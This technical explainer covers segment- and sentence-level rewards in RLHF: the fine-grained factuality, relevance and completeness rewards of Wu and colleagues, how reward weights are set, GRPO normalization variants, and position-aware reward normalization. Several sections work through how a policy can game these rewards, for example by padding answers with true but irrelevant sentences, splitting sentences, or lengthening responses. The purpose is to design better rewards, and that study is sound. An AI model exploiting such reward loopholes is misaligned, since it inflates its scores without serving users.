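Using a whole-response model to score segments made the policy worse than it had been before training. Standard training uses such a model's output only at the last token, as *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* explains, so the model isn't trained to score unfinished answers. The short responses suggest that unfinished answers got low scores. Each additional segment would then have reduced the policy's total reward, and the policy could have avoided that loss by stopping early. Yin and colleagues didn't publish the individual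 scores, so this explanation is a guess.

With a single reward at the end, the segment model did about as well as the whole-response model. It apparently didn't score complete responses more accurately, so its advantage must come from the way PPO used its rewards. Reward density is the obvious candidate, but going from one reward to many also replaced the average with a sum and changed the normalization and the size of the total reward. The gain of 3.9 points could partly reflect those changes. The mismatch between average and sum did not prevent an improvement in this setting, since using the average itself as the reward gave a lower score.

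Qiu and colleagues ran similar experiments with a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy and a reinforcement learning algorithm that doesn't use a value model. The table shows how often their sentence-level method beat each alternative on the AlpacaEval prompts, as judged by DeepSeek-V3.

| Alternative | Win rate of the sentence method (%) | Length-controlled (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 79.1 | 62.0 |
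| Whole-response model, one reward at the end | 58.5 | 51.4 |
| Whole-response model, score differences per sentence | 76.5 | 59.5 |
| Sentence model, one reward at the end | 55.8 | 53.4 |

Here too, a whole-response model scored parts of responses poorly, and the resulting policy was apparently little better than the starting model. This is more surprising than Yin and colleagues' result, because the differences between successive scores add up to the final score minus a constant that depends only on the prompt. If the sentences have equal weights, each token's advantage is the final score minus the score just before its sentence, apart from the KL penalty. Subtracting a number that depends only on earlier text doesn't change the average policy update, but it can add noise. The intermediate scores were probably so unreliable that the noise outweighed any benefit.

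The comparison in the last row is cleaner than its counterpart in the Phi3-mini experiment because both sides use the same reward model and total reward, and only the timing of the reward differs. Per-sentence rewards won 55.8% of the comparisons, or 53.4% after correcting for length, in a single training run for each method. Their advantage over ordinary RLHF nearly disappears after correcting for length, with a win rate of 51.4%.

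## Combining factuality, relevance and completeness rewards

A reward model trained on one kind of error gives no indication of how much that error matters compared with another kind. Wu and colleagues therefore give each of their three reward models a weight and add the weighted scores. The reward at token $t$ is

$$r_t = \sum_{k=1}^{3}\sum_{j=1}^{L_k} \mathbb{1}(t = T_j^k)\, w_k R_{\phi_k}(x,y,j) \;-\; \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

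The index $k$ runs over relevance, factuality and completeness. Each model $k$ uses its own division of the response into $L_k$ segments. Its score for segment $j$, multiplied by the weight $w_k$, is assigned to token $T_j^k$, where that segment ends. The last term is the usual KL penalty.

The main experiment used weights of 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factuality and 0.3 for completeness. For example, a model asked who was prime minister of Canada in 1920 might answer, "Robert Borden was prime minister until 1920. Arthur Meighen took over in 1921, and was a lawyer by training." The second sentence is false because Meighen took over in July 1920, and his profession is irrelevant. The completeness model might give this answer 0.14, about the trained policy's average on the test questions.

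| Where the reward arrives | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | Reward before the KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the first sentence | +0.3 | +0.5 | – | +0.8 |
| Comma after "1921" | +0.3 | – | – | +0.3 |
| End of the second sentence | −0.3 | −0.5 | +0.042 | −0.758 |

The wrong date comes just before a reward of +0.3, and the penalty for it comes only after a true remark about Meighen's training. PPO can still attribute the penalty to the date, but only if the value model has learned to predict a penalty once the date appears.

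The weights are also a poor guide to how much each criterion counts, because the three models give rewards at different frequencies. In a sentence with two sub-sentences, relevance can add or subtract up to 0.6 and factuality up to 0.5, although factuality has the larger weight. The relevance model's training data had about five sub-sentences per answer, so relevance could add or subtract about 1.5 over a whole answer, while the completeness score counts only once.

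### The question-answering experiment

The policy was T5-large, which has about 770 million parameters. For comparison, Wu and colleagues trained the same starting policy using a preference model that gave each response a single reward. They also fine-tuned a T5 model on human-written answers to all the training questions.

During training, the policy sampled 80,000 answers of at most 200 tokens each, with four answers per question on each of about five passes through the questions. The value model was the smaller T5-base because of limited memory. A run took about 15 hours on two A100 GPUs, and using three reward models instead of one added roughly 1% to the training time.

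The strength of the KL penalty, $\beta$, and GAE's $\lambda$ were tuned separately for each method. The best values were $\beta = 0.3$ and $\lambda = 0.95$ for the three rewards, and $\beta = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 0.99$ for the preference reward. A higher $\lambda$ makes sense for the preference reward because it comes only at the end of the response and has to affect the advantage estimates for much earlier tokens. A prediction error 50 tokens later keeps about 61% of its weight at $\lambda = 0.99$ but only 8% at 0.95. The table gives averages over three runs on the test set.

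| Policy | Sub-sentences judged relevant | Sentences judged true | Completeness score | ROUGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.513 | 0.749 | −0.053 | 48.96 |
| Fine-tuned on all human answers | 0.508 | 0.756 | 0.044 | 49.63 |
| Preference-based RLHF | 0.482 | 0.781 | 0.101 | 49.84 |
| Three combined rewards | 0.513 | 0.816 | 0.139 | 49.93 |

The first three scores come from the same reward models that trained the last policy, so its lead in factuality and completeness is partly a result of training on those scores. Its relevance score is no higher than the starting policy's, so the relevance reward apparently only prevented the decline that occurred under preference-based training. ROUGE, the only independent measure in the table, differs little between the policies and depends heavily on matching the style of the reference answers. ChatGPT, given one example answer, scored only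 40.92, although its answers were mostly concise and factual.

Human judgements are better evidence. The workers who had labeled the training data marked errors in answers to 200 test questions. The policy trained with three rewards made the fewest factual errors. Preference-based RLHF also reduced factual errors greatly, but it produced more irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text than the starting policy. For example, both trained policies corrected Meighen's dates in the question about Canada, but the preference-trained one then added a sentence about when he led the Conservative Party.

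Workers also compared answers in pairs.

| Three combined rewards against | Criterion | Better (%) | Tied (%) | Worse (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | Completeness | 23.0 | 65.5 | 11.5 |
| Fine-tuned on all human answers | Completeness | 22.0 | 61.0 | 17.0 |
| Preference-based RLHF | Completeness | 19.5 | 71.0 | 9.5 |
| Preference-based RLHF | Overall quality | 30.5 | 45.0 | 24.5 |

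If the last row covers the same 200 questions, it represents 61 wins and 49 losses. Two equally good policies would produce a split at least that uneven more than a quarter of the time. The completeness result against preference-based RLHF, 39 wins to 19, is much harder to attribute to chance. So the experiment gives good evidence that the answers were more complete, but only weak evidence that people preferred them overall. The baseline was also easy to beat in one respect, since its reward model ranked pairs only slightly better than chance.

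### How the rewards conflict

On the development questions, the factuality reward rose throughout training. The relevance reward rose quickly for about 250 steps and then fell, while the completeness reward fell at first and then rose, until the three reached a balance. Wu and colleagues compare relevance to precision and completeness to recall. Leaving out a doubtful piece of background helps relevance but may hurt completeness.

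They then changed only the relevance weight, with factuality fixed at 0.5 and completeness at 0.3.

| Relevance weight | Judged relevant | Judged true | Completeness | ROUGE | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.637 | 0.760 | −0.231 | 48.99 | 74.9 |
| 0.3 | 0.513 | 0.816 | 0.139 | 49.93 | 98.7 |
| 0.2 | 0.425 | 0.860 | 0.241 | 48.72 | 109.6 |

The weight mostly controls how much background the policy includes. When asked when the French joined the American revolution, all three policies began with the same sentences about French supplies and the treaty of 1778. The policy trained with a weight of 0.3 added that Britain then declared war, and the one trained with 0.2 also named the treaties involved. Wu and colleagues checked 30 examples by hand and found the same tradeoff between short, relevant answers and long, complete ones in 24 of them. They present adjusting the weight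 as a way to customize a model for different users.

That is useful, but the relevance model is least reliable on background, as its sampled errors showed. Raising the relevance weight therefore shortens answers more reliably than it improves the choice of what to include.

In the factuality column, the shortest answers score worst, with 24% of sentences judged false against 18.4% at the middle setting, but they are also about a quarter shorter. If sentences were equally long in both, the two policies wrote almost the same number of false sentences per answer, and the middle one wrote more true ones. A reader who wants only the direct answer may therefore lose no accuracy by choosing the short version.

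Removing a reward model altogether had larger effects. These figures are for the development set, so the scores with all three models differ slightly from the test results.

| Reward models used | Judged relevant | Judged true | Completeness | ROUGE | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 0.514 | 0.735 | 0.065 | 43.13 | 96.7 |
| All three | 0.516 | 0.825 | 0.266 | 44.29 | 101.8 |
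| Without relevance | 0.249 | 0.771 | 0.742 | 38.52 | 179.3 |
| Without factuality | 0.716 | 0.640 | −0.177 | 43.18 | 78.1 |
| Without completeness | 0.565 | 0.799 | 0.123 | 43.61 | 93.9 |

Without the relevance model, the policy copied a lot of text from the passages. When asked how much it cost to raise the cruise ship *Costa Concordia*, it recounted the accident and salvage, then gave the total cost of the disaster twice. Without the factuality model, it answered in one sentence that raising the ship cost about $2 billion. The passage gives that figure for the entire disaster, including compensation and scrapping.

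The completeness model had the least effect at these weights. Without it, the completeness score was still higher than the starting policy's, and answers were only slightly shorter. Rewarding true statements sentence by sentence apparently had some of the same effect.

### Why paying for true sentences rewards length

The factuality model pays $+w_2$ for a sentence that it judges true and $-w_2$ for one that it judges false. If a new sentence has a probability $p$ of passing, its expected payment is

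$$w_2\,p - w_2(1-p) = w_2(2p-1)$$

The expected reward for an extra sentence is positive whenever its probability of passing, $p$, is above one half. About three quarters of the starting policy's sentences passed, so with $w_2 = 0.5$ an extra sentence earned about +0.25 on average. A sentence copied from the passages should pass almost every time and earn close to +0.5.

The relevance model is supposed to stop the policy from adding true, irrelevant sentences, but its penalty depends on how punctuation divides them into sub-sentences. Leaving out completeness and the KL penalty, such a sentence earns $0.5 - n w_1$, where $n$ is the number of sub-sentences and $w_1$ is the relevance weight.

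| Relevance weight | One sub-sentence | Two sub-sentences | Three sub-sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | +0.1 | −0.3 | −0.7 |
| 0.3 | +0.2 | −0.1 | −0.4 |
| 0.2 | +0.3 | +0.1 | −0.1 |

A true but irrelevant sentence increases the total reward at every weight tested if it has no commas, and at a weight of 0.2 even if it has one. Splitting sentences also increases the reward. Two relevant, true clauses joined by a comma receive 0.6 for relevance and 0.5 for factuality, and the same clauses written as separate sentences receive another 0.5 for the same information.

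The run without the relevance model shows the effect of this incentive. The policy still received a factuality reward, but the share of true sentences fell from 0.825 to 0.771 and answers were 76% longer. PPO maximizes the total reward, not the share of true sentences. If sentence length stayed the same, the total factuality reward per answer rose by about 47% even though the number of false sentences more than doubled.

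One remedy is to give true sentences a factuality reward of zero and keep the penalty for false ones. The factuality model then no longer rewards padding, but it doesn't reward useful information either, so the completeness reward would have to keep the policy from omitting too much. At a weight of 0.3, the completeness reward is probably too weak to do that.

Another remedy is to make each further claim worth less. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) scores a well-formed answer with $F$ supported claims out of $T$ as

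$$\frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\,\mathbb{1}(y \succ y_{\text{ref}})$$

The last term adds $\mu$ to the reward if a language model judges the answer better than one from a reference model, and $\lambda$ here is a weight. Going from one supported claim to two raises the logarithm by 0.41, while going from ten to eleven raises it by 0.09, so making an answer longer with supported claims can still increase the reward, but by less each time.

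*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* starts from an ideal objective that uses proportions instead of counts. This objective is a weighted sum of the proportion of relevant facts that the answer covers and the proportion of its claims that are true. Adding a true but irrelevant claim leaves the first proportion unchanged and raises the second only slightly, for example from 80% to 82% if eight of the answer's ten claims were already true. Both papers, however, assign rewards only to the answer as a whole.

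### Setting the weights

Wu and colleagues fixed the factuality weight at 0.5 and searched values from 0 to 0.5 for the relevance and completeness weights. They chose the combination that let all three rewards increase during training. This criterion is sensible, and a project with different reward models could extend it.

1. Score a few hundred of the starting policy's responses with every reward model. For each response, add up the weighted rewards from each model separately, and compare how much these totals vary. A reward whose total varies five times as much as another's will dominate from the start, even if its weight is smaller. Completeness scores need particular attention because their scale and zero point are arbitrary.
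2. Calculate what the formula pays for easy additions, such as a true but irrelevant sentence, a repeated sentence or a sentence split in two. If any of them makes a profit, change the weights or the payment for correct text before training.
3. Hold one weight fixed and vary the others in short runs. Include a run with each weight at zero, which shows what that reward model contributes.
4. Plot each reward separately during training, both as an average per segment and as a total per response. Plot response length alongside them.
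5. Choose between the finished policies with a measure that was not part of the reward, preferably human comparisons on new prompts.

The combined reward can keep rising while one component dominates and the others fall. Better signs of this are a component reward that drops below its starting level, responses that approach the length limit, and a component's total reward that rises while its average per segment falls. In the run without the relevance model, the relevance score fell to half its starting value and the average response length reached 179, against a limit of 200. This run also had a higher total factuality reward than the run with all three models, but a lower average per segment. Of the tested weights of 0.2 and 0.4, one pushed relevance below its starting level and the other pushed completeness below its own.

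Reward weights that are well balanced early in training may not stay that way. *SAW* (2026) trained a tool-using model with equal weights on correctness and format, and the correctness reward soon leveled off while the format reward kept changing. *SAW* therefore adjusts the weights by stage of training. This adds another thing to tune, and a run that goes wrong is easier to diagnose when the weights are fixed.

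### Normalizing several rewards

Much of the work since 2025 uses GRPO, which has no value model. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt and computes each response's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the response's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. The usual approach with several rewards is to add them before this normalization. *GDPO* (2026) points out that different combinations of rewards can then produce the same advantage, so it normalizes each reward separately before adding them.

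| Answer | Factuality | Relevance | Advantage if added first | Advantage if normalized first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | −0.58 | −0.42 |
| B | 0 | 1 | −0.58 | −0.73 |
| C | 1 | 1 | +1.73 | +1.58 |
| D | 1 | 0 | −0.58 | −0.42 |

Adding the rewards before normalizing gives the irrelevant answer A and the false answer B the same advantage. Normalizing each reward first gives B the lower advantage, because fewer answers in this group are false than irrelevant. *GDPO* then rescales the advantages across the batch, a step the table omits. *GDPO* reports consistent gains over GRPO on tool use, mathematics and programming. *BalCapRL* (2026), which trains models to describe images, proves that in general, adding the rewards first discards all information except their weighted sum.

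Whether two answers with the same weighted sum should get the same advantage depends on what the weights mean. If a developer chose the weights deliberately, the answers are equally good by the developer's standard and should get the same advantage. Normalizing each reward separately changes the effective weights from prompt to prompt, depending on which error is rare. Separate normalization is more useful when the rewards' scales are arbitrary. *LongWriter-Zero* (2025) combines reward models for length, format and writing quality, and normalizes their rewards first so that length and format don't overwhelm quality.

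*CorrGRPO* (2026) makes a smaller change: it still adds the rewards first and keeps the differences between totals, but replaces the standard deviation with a number based on the correlations between rewards. This prevents a reward with a large scale from shrinking the whole update just because it varies a lot. But all the differences within a group are still divided by the same number, so the large reward continues to decide which answers rank highest. Someone whose length reward outweighs their factuality reward would still have to change the weights.

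### Sending each reward to its own part of the text

Unlike these normalizations, the formula of Wu and colleagues places rewards at specific points within a response. But it adds them into a single stream, so a penalty for a false sentence can also lower the advantage of an earlier clause that was only there for relevance. *Thinkquel* (2025) uses separate streams. Its model writes a plan and then an SQL query. Rewards for format and for choosing the right tables and columns go to the tokens of the plan, and rewards for whether the query runs, matches the expected result and follows the plan go to the tokens of the query.

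The routing is simple because the two parts don't overlap and each has its own tests. *SD-GRPO* (2026) relies on a similar structure in long image descriptions, scoring each segment against its own reference text. In an ordinary answer, however, relevance and factuality apply to the same words, and completeness concerns what the answer leaves out. The gains in *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* were smallest with three rewards, so separate streams may help least when three criteria overlap.

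### Larger models

No published work appears to have repeated the 2023 comparison on a larger policy. In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen and colleagues used no policy larger than T5-large, trained on each criterion separately, and left models such as Llama 2 to future work. Other projects reused the data or reward models to study trade-offs. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023) used them for multi-objective preference training, while *Merge and Guide* (2025) and *Bone Soups* used them to let a user adjust the balance between goals after training.

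Some of the 2023 findings have parallels in larger models. Training LLaVA-7B with Jing and Du's three reward models also outperformed preference-based training, but all three assessed factuality, so they were less likely to conflict. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) used criteria closer to those of the 2023 work, training Qwen3-4B and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with rewards for relevance, coverage and grounding in sources. Strict grounding rewards made answers safer but less detailed, while coverage rewards alone restored content but weakened grounding. The best compromise used all three, without making the rest of the reward depend on passing a grounding test.

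That supports combining the criteria, but it doesn't test whether rewarding each one at its own density helps. A proper replication would need new annotation as well as a larger policy. Given the same passages, a current model would probably make fewer of the errors that the published reward models detect, and disagreements over background would make up a larger share of the remaining problems.

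## Normalizing segment rewards by position

A reward model's scores have an arbitrary zero point and scale, so most PPO software normalizes them before the policy trains on them. It subtracts a mean and divides by a standard deviation, so the scores average about 0 and have a standard deviation of about 1. This is routine when each response gets one score, but Yin and colleagues had to redesign the step for segments. Without the redesign, their method did worse than ordinary RLHF on their main benchmark.

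### Normalizing one score per response

Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) reconstructs the normalization procedure from OpenAI's 2019 code. The frozen starting model answers a sample of prompts, and the reward model scores the answers. The code computes the scores' mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and from then on replaces every score $r$ with $(r-\mu)/\sigma$. With a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, a score of 5 becomes 1. The code does this before and after training the reward model, since training changes the scale.

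The scale of the rewards matters mainly because of the KL penalty. If a new reward model's scores vary ten times as much, the same $\beta$ restrains the policy only a tenth as strongly. Centering the rewards means the value model doesn't have to learn a large offset. The blog post *ppo norm* (2023) argues that neither scaling nor centering is necessary in principle, because dividing a single reward by $\sigma$ has the same effect as multiplying $\beta$ by $\sigma$, and a good value model can learn a constant shift.

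According to a footnote in the post, a shift at every token adds up over the remaining tokens, and the value model may be able to learn to predict the total. But predicting it doesn't remove the incentive to change the length of the response, which summed segment rewards also create.

*Stop Summation* (2025) describes a case in mathematical reasoning, where a reward model scores each step. An early version of the training subtracted the average reward of other responses from every step. If two responses had the same total reward, the one with more steps lost more, so the policy eventually learned to write everything as a single, very long step.

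### Why segments need more than one mean

Yin and colleagues found that the first segments of responses, both in their preference data and in PPO training, were often phrases like greetings. These do little to answer the prompt and tend to score lower than later segments. Subtracting a mean taken over all segments therefore gives an ordinary opening a clearly negative reward. They warn that this discourages necessary openings and produces an "impolite LM".

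Their solution is a position-aware normalizer, which uses a different mean and deviation depending on where the segment stands in the response. They estimate it once, before PPO starts:

1. Draw 60,000 data points at random from preference-700K. Divide the responses into segments and score every segment with the trained reward model.
2. Record each segment's relative position $p = t/T$, where $t$ is its number in the response and $T$ is the number of segments.
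3. For every value of $p$ that occurs, compute the mean and standard deviation of the rewards found there.
4. Fit one straight line to the means and another to the deviations, with $\log p$ as the predictor:

$$\text{Mean}(p) = w_\mu \log p + b_\mu, \qquad \text{Std}(p) = w_\sigma \log p + b_\sigma$$

5. During PPO, replace each segment reward $r$ with $(r - \text{Mean}(p))/\text{Std}(p)$.

Step 2 needs segments numbered from 1. Elsewhere the paper numbers them from 0, which would give the first segment $p = 0$, where the logarithm is undefined. The last segment always has $p = 1$ and $\log p = 0$, so $b_\mu$ and $b_\sigma$ are the fitted mean and deviation at the end of a response. The logarithm changes quickly at first and slowly later, rising as much between $p = 0.1$ and $p = 0.2$ as between $p = 0.5$ and $p = 1$. This suits responses whose opening rewards differ from the rest.

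Yin and colleagues use a Huber regressor for the fit. It treats small errors like ordinary least squares but counts large ones in proportion to their size instead of their square, so outliers have less influence. Outliers are likely here because some of the means will come from only a handful of segments. If responses have up to 60 segments, there are 1,102 possible values of $p$, and about three quarters of them, such as 17/53, occur at only one response length, while every response contributes a segment to $p = 1$. Yin and colleagues don't mention weighting the points by how many segments they represent. Weighting them, or pooling neighboring positions, would be an easy improvement.

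### An example with ten segments

As an invented example, suppose the regression gives $\text{Mean}(p) = 0.5 \log p + 1.0$ and $\text{Std}(p) = 0.1 \log p + 0.8$, with natural logarithms. For the first of ten segments, $p = 0.1$ and $\log p \approx -2.30$, so the mean is about −0.15 and the standard deviation about 0.57. Across all ten positions, the global mean is about 0.60 and the global standard deviation about 0.8.

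| Segment | Score | Mean(p) | Std(p) | Normalized by position | Normalized globally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.1 | −0.15 | 0.57 | +0.09 | −0.88 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.64 | +0.01 | −0.50 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.73 | −0.07 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.00 | +0.50 |

All four segments are about average for their positions, so the position-aware normalizer gives them rewards near zero. The global normalizer penalizes the opening and rewards the ending, although neither is unusual for its position.

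### What the normalizer contributed

Yin and colleagues trained Phi3-mini with their segment rewards, treating the scores in four ways: leaving them unchanged, normalizing them with the global statistics, normalizing them with the mean and standard deviation of last segments only, which imitates the usual practice for whole responses, and normalizing them with the regression. The table also includes their whole-response baseline and the starting model. Arena-Hard measures the win rate against an older GPT-4 on 500 difficult queries, and MT-Bench is an average grade on 80 conversations.

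| Normalizer | AlpacaEval, length-controlled (%) | AlpacaEval, raw (%) | Length (characters) | Arena-Hard (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.64 | 24.10 | 2,446 | 29.9 | 7.25 |
| Global | 17.34 | 22.11 | 2,420 | 31.3 | 7.14 |
| Last segments | 20.30 | 24.72 | 2,551 | 29.2 | 7.10 |
| Regression on position | 31.05 | 34.53 | 2,257 | 34.0 | 7.65 |
| Whole-response reward | 27.05 | 29.07 | 2,164 | 31.3 | 7.46 |
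| Starting model | 18.89 | 14.41 | 1,473 | 25.1 | 7.33 |

On the length-controlled measure, the segment method leads the whole-response reward by 4 points with the regression but falls about 7 to 10 points behind with any of the simpler treatments. Its advantage on this measure therefore depends entirely on the normalizer. The global version scored below the starting model. The length correction doesn't explain the gap, because the raw win rates differ by about as much.

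The Arena-Hard differences are much smaller. The regression leads the simpler treatments by 2.7 to 4.8 points, and the global version ties with the whole-response reward. A win rate near 30% on 500 queries has a sampling error of about 2 points, so chance could explain much of the smallest gap. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 10 points on AlpacaEval, which has more prompts. However, the paper reports only one result per treatment and does not measure how much results would vary across repeated training runs.

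### Is it really about greetings?

The "impolite LM" explanation is plausible but can't be complete. Suppose a ten-segment response has a greeting that scores −0.1 and nine other segments that score 0.7 each. With the invented coefficients, dropping the greeting raises the policy's reward under both normalizers.

| Normalizer | Total with greeting | Total without greeting | Gain from dropping it |
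|---|---|---|---|
| Global | 0.25 | 1.13 | 0.88 |
| By position | 0.46 | 1.54 | 1.08 |

Without the greeting, a segment with real content comes first, where the position-aware mean is low, so it gets a large reward. Subtracting the position-aware mean can't change which of two responses with the same number of segments has the higher total reward, because it subtracts the same amount from both totals. Only the deviation can change that order, by giving some positions more weight than others.

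The benefit may come from how PPO learns. Yin and colleagues start the value model from the same model as the policy, not from the reward model, so its initial predictions don't account for the low scores of openings. Under the global normalizer, the tokens of almost any opening would then get negative advantages, and the policy could stop using its usual greetings before the value model learned to predict those scores. Centering rewards at every position avoids this. The paper doesn't report separate runs that adjust only the mean or only the deviation by position, which would help separate these effects. It also doesn't report greeting counts, which would test the claim about politeness.

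Subtracting the last-segment mean also produced the longest AlpacaEval responses, which is unexpected if rewards rise towards the end, as in the example. There, subtracting the mean of 1.0 makes an average segment worth about −0.5, so the policy should write less. Perhaps closing phrases score low, as openings do. A straight line in $\log p$ can't represent that pattern, because it can only rise or fall from beginning to end. Yin and colleagues suggest non-linear functions or additional features as future work.

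### Where the fitted lines can fail

The regression doesn't keep the fitted deviation above zero. In the example, the deviation reaches zero only at $p \approx 0.0003$, which would take a response of about 3,000 segments. But if the slope were 0.2 instead of 0.1, it would reach zero at $p \approx 0.018$, the first segment of a response with about 55 segments. That length is realistic because the policy could write up to 1,024 tokens, or roughly 47 to 102 segments of the usual size. In slightly shorter responses, a slightly unusual opening would get an enormous reward. In longer ones, the deviation would be negative and good openings would be penalized. The paper gives neither the fitted slopes nor a lower limit for the deviation. Anyone reusing the method should set a limit, such as the smallest deviation measured at a position with plenty of data.

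A milder version of the problem exists even with a safe slope. With the original coefficients, a greeting that scores −0.1 gets +0.09 in a response of ten segments but +2.09 in a response of fifty, because the lines predict a lower mean and a smaller deviation at $p = 0.02$ than at $p = 0.1$. The policy therefore gets a higher reward for the same greeting by writing a longer response. Very small values of $p$ occur only in long responses, so the regression can't separate the effect of an early position from that of a long response.

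Another weakness is that the calibration text comes from a preference dataset and includes responses that people rejected, whereas OpenAI's 2019 code used the starting model's own answers. As training improves the policy, its segments should score higher than the calibration text at every position. The average segment then earns a positive reward, so the policy can again increase its total reward by writing more. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) observed this kind of drift with whole-response rewards. In ordinary PPO training, the scores moved steadily away from their original distribution and developed a long tail, but human judges did not find the responses better. Calibrating on the starting policy's answers would match the policy better at the start of training, but its scores would still drift.

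Finally, $p$ depends on $T$, which is unknown until the response ends. This isn't a problem in PPO, which scores only finished responses, but the normalizer can't be used to score a response while the policy is still writing it. The normalizer also treats the last segment of a response that hits the token limit as a conclusion, with $p = 1$, even if it stops mid-argument. Using the segment's number from the start instead of its relative position would avoid both problems, but would no longer identify endings.

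### Running statistics and other alternatives

Instead of fixing the mean and deviation in advance, the software can update them from the rewards it sees during training. *Secrets of RLHF* tested several versions on a 7-billion-parameter Chinese model with one reward per response. Dividing by a running deviation alone made no real difference. What helped was to normalize the reward and then clip it:

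$$\tilde r = \text{clip}\left(\frac{r - \bar r}{\sigma(r)},\, -\delta,\, \delta\right)$$

Here $\bar r$ and $\sigma(r)$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards, and $\delta$ is the largest reward or penalty allowed. PPO-max, the paper's recommended recipe, computes both statistics from the training history and adds the KL penalty afterwards. Looser limits raised rewards late in training but did not improve human evaluation results, so the paper advises combining a fairly loose limit with other restraints on the policy.

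For segments, one could keep a separate running mean and standard deviation for each of, for example, ten bands of position. These statistics would adapt as the policy changed, keep the average segment's reward near zero, and fit any pattern, including low scores at both ends. But the value model would have to predict rewards whose normalization keeps changing. And if the policy's responses became very similar, the standard deviation would shrink and trivial differences in score would become large rewards. Yin and colleagues didn't compare their regression with running statistics of any kind.

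Splitting the statistics by prompt is less practical. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which trains image generators, tracks a separate running mean and deviation for each prompt, so a hard prompt doesn't make every attempt look bad. This requires many attempts at each prompt, but Yin and colleagues sampled one response per prompt and went through the prompts at most twice, so each prompt would have at most one earlier response. *Rectifying LLM Thought from Lens of Optimization* (2025) pools all segments from a batch, or from a group of responses to the same prompt, which provides enough data but again ignores position.

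The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes two other ways to keep step rewards from accumulating. Clip limits high rewards, and Delta replaces each step's reward with the difference between neighboring steps' rewards. With Delta, as with the sentence rewards of Qiu and colleagues, the intermediate scores cancel in the sum, so extra steps can't inflate the total. But Delta doesn't remove the effect of position. If openings always score low, the difference between the first and second segments' scores will reflect their positions as much as their quality.

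## Placing segment rewards on tokens in PPO

After normalization each segment has one reward, but ordinary PPO software requires a reward for every token. In verl, an open-source training library, the function that computes advantages takes a table with one row per response and one column per token. Anyone using segment rewards with such software has to decide how to fill in the columns. Yin and colleagues tried three ways, and the resulting models' scores on Arena-Hard differed by up to 16 points.

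### Three placements

Suppose a segment has $n$ tokens and a reward $R$. The simplest choice is to put all of $R$ on the last token and zero on the others, as Wu and colleagues do. Yin and colleagues split the reward evenly in their main experiments, so each token gets $R/n$. The third option is to give every token the full $R$. The table shows all three options for a four-token segment with a reward of 2.

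| Placement | Token rewards | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | 0, 0, 0, 2 | 2 |
| Even split | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 2 |
| Repeated | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 8 |

The first two keep the segment's total, while repetition multiplies it by the segment's length. This can change the sign of a response's total reward. If a 4-token segment earns +1 and a 20-token segment earns −0.5, the response should total +0.5, but with repetition it gets 4 − 10 = −6. Segments in the better runs averaged 10 to 22 tokens, so repetition also makes rewards more than ten times as large relative to the KL penalty, unless $\beta$ increases to match.

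### Advantages within a four-token segment

PPO turns these rewards into advantages with GAE, usually with $\gamma = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.95$, according to *Overview of RL for LLMs* (2026). To isolate the effect of placement, suppose the value model predicts zero everywhere, there is no KL penalty, and the response ends with this segment. A token's advantage is then the sum of the rewards from that token onward, each multiplied by $\lambda$ once for every token of distance. The first token of the even split therefore has an advantage of $0.5 \times (1 + 0.95 + 0.95^2 + 0.95^3) \approx 1.85$.

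| Placement | Advantages at $\lambda = 1$ | Advantages at $\lambda = 0.95$ |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 1.71, 1.81, 1.90, 2.00 |
| Even split | 2, 1.5, 1, 0.5 | 1.85, 1.43, 0.98, 0.50 |
| Repeated | 8, 6, 4, 2 | 7.42, 5.71, 3.90, 2.00 |

An even split therefore gives earlier tokens more credit, because each token's credit includes its own share of the segment reward and the shares of all later tokens. At $\lambda = 1$, the last token of a 15-token segment gets a fifteenth of the first token's credit. If more segments followed, their rewards would add the same amount to every token in the segment at $\lambda = 1$, so the differences in credit would remain.

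This slope might suit segments cut by entropy, although Yin and colleagues don't argue for it on those grounds. Each segment after the first begins with an uncertain token, which is often the one that involved a real choice. After "brist", the rest of "bristlecone" is nearly certain, and training hardly changes a probability that is already close to 1, whatever the token's advantage. If later tokens are this predictable, placement would matter less than the table suggests. But with a cutoff of 1.75, a token inside a segment can be about as uncertain as an even choice among five or six tokens, so later tokens can involve real choices too.

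### Rewards that arrive before their cause

A token's advantage leaves out the rewards on earlier tokens. *llm rl variance* gives the usual reason, which is that past rewards don't depend on the current action, so including them only makes credit assignment harder. But past rewards do depend on the current action when a segment's reward is split evenly across its tokens, because the reward model scores the segment only once it is complete. In a four-token segment, the first token's share depends partly on the fourth token. PPO therefore leaves three quarters of the reward out of the fourth token's advantage, even though that token affected all of it.

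Splitting a segment's reward evenly across its tokens can change which choice PPO reinforces. Suppose one option for the last token of a four-token segment raises that segment's reward by 2 but lowers the next segment's reward by 1, for a net gain of 1. If the whole reward is placed on the last token, PPO credits the option with 2 − 1 = +1. With an even split, the last token gets only a quarter of the increase, so PPO credits the option with 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 and learns to avoid it. A value model can't correct this, because its prediction before the token is the same for every option and its prediction after the token covers only the rewards still to come.

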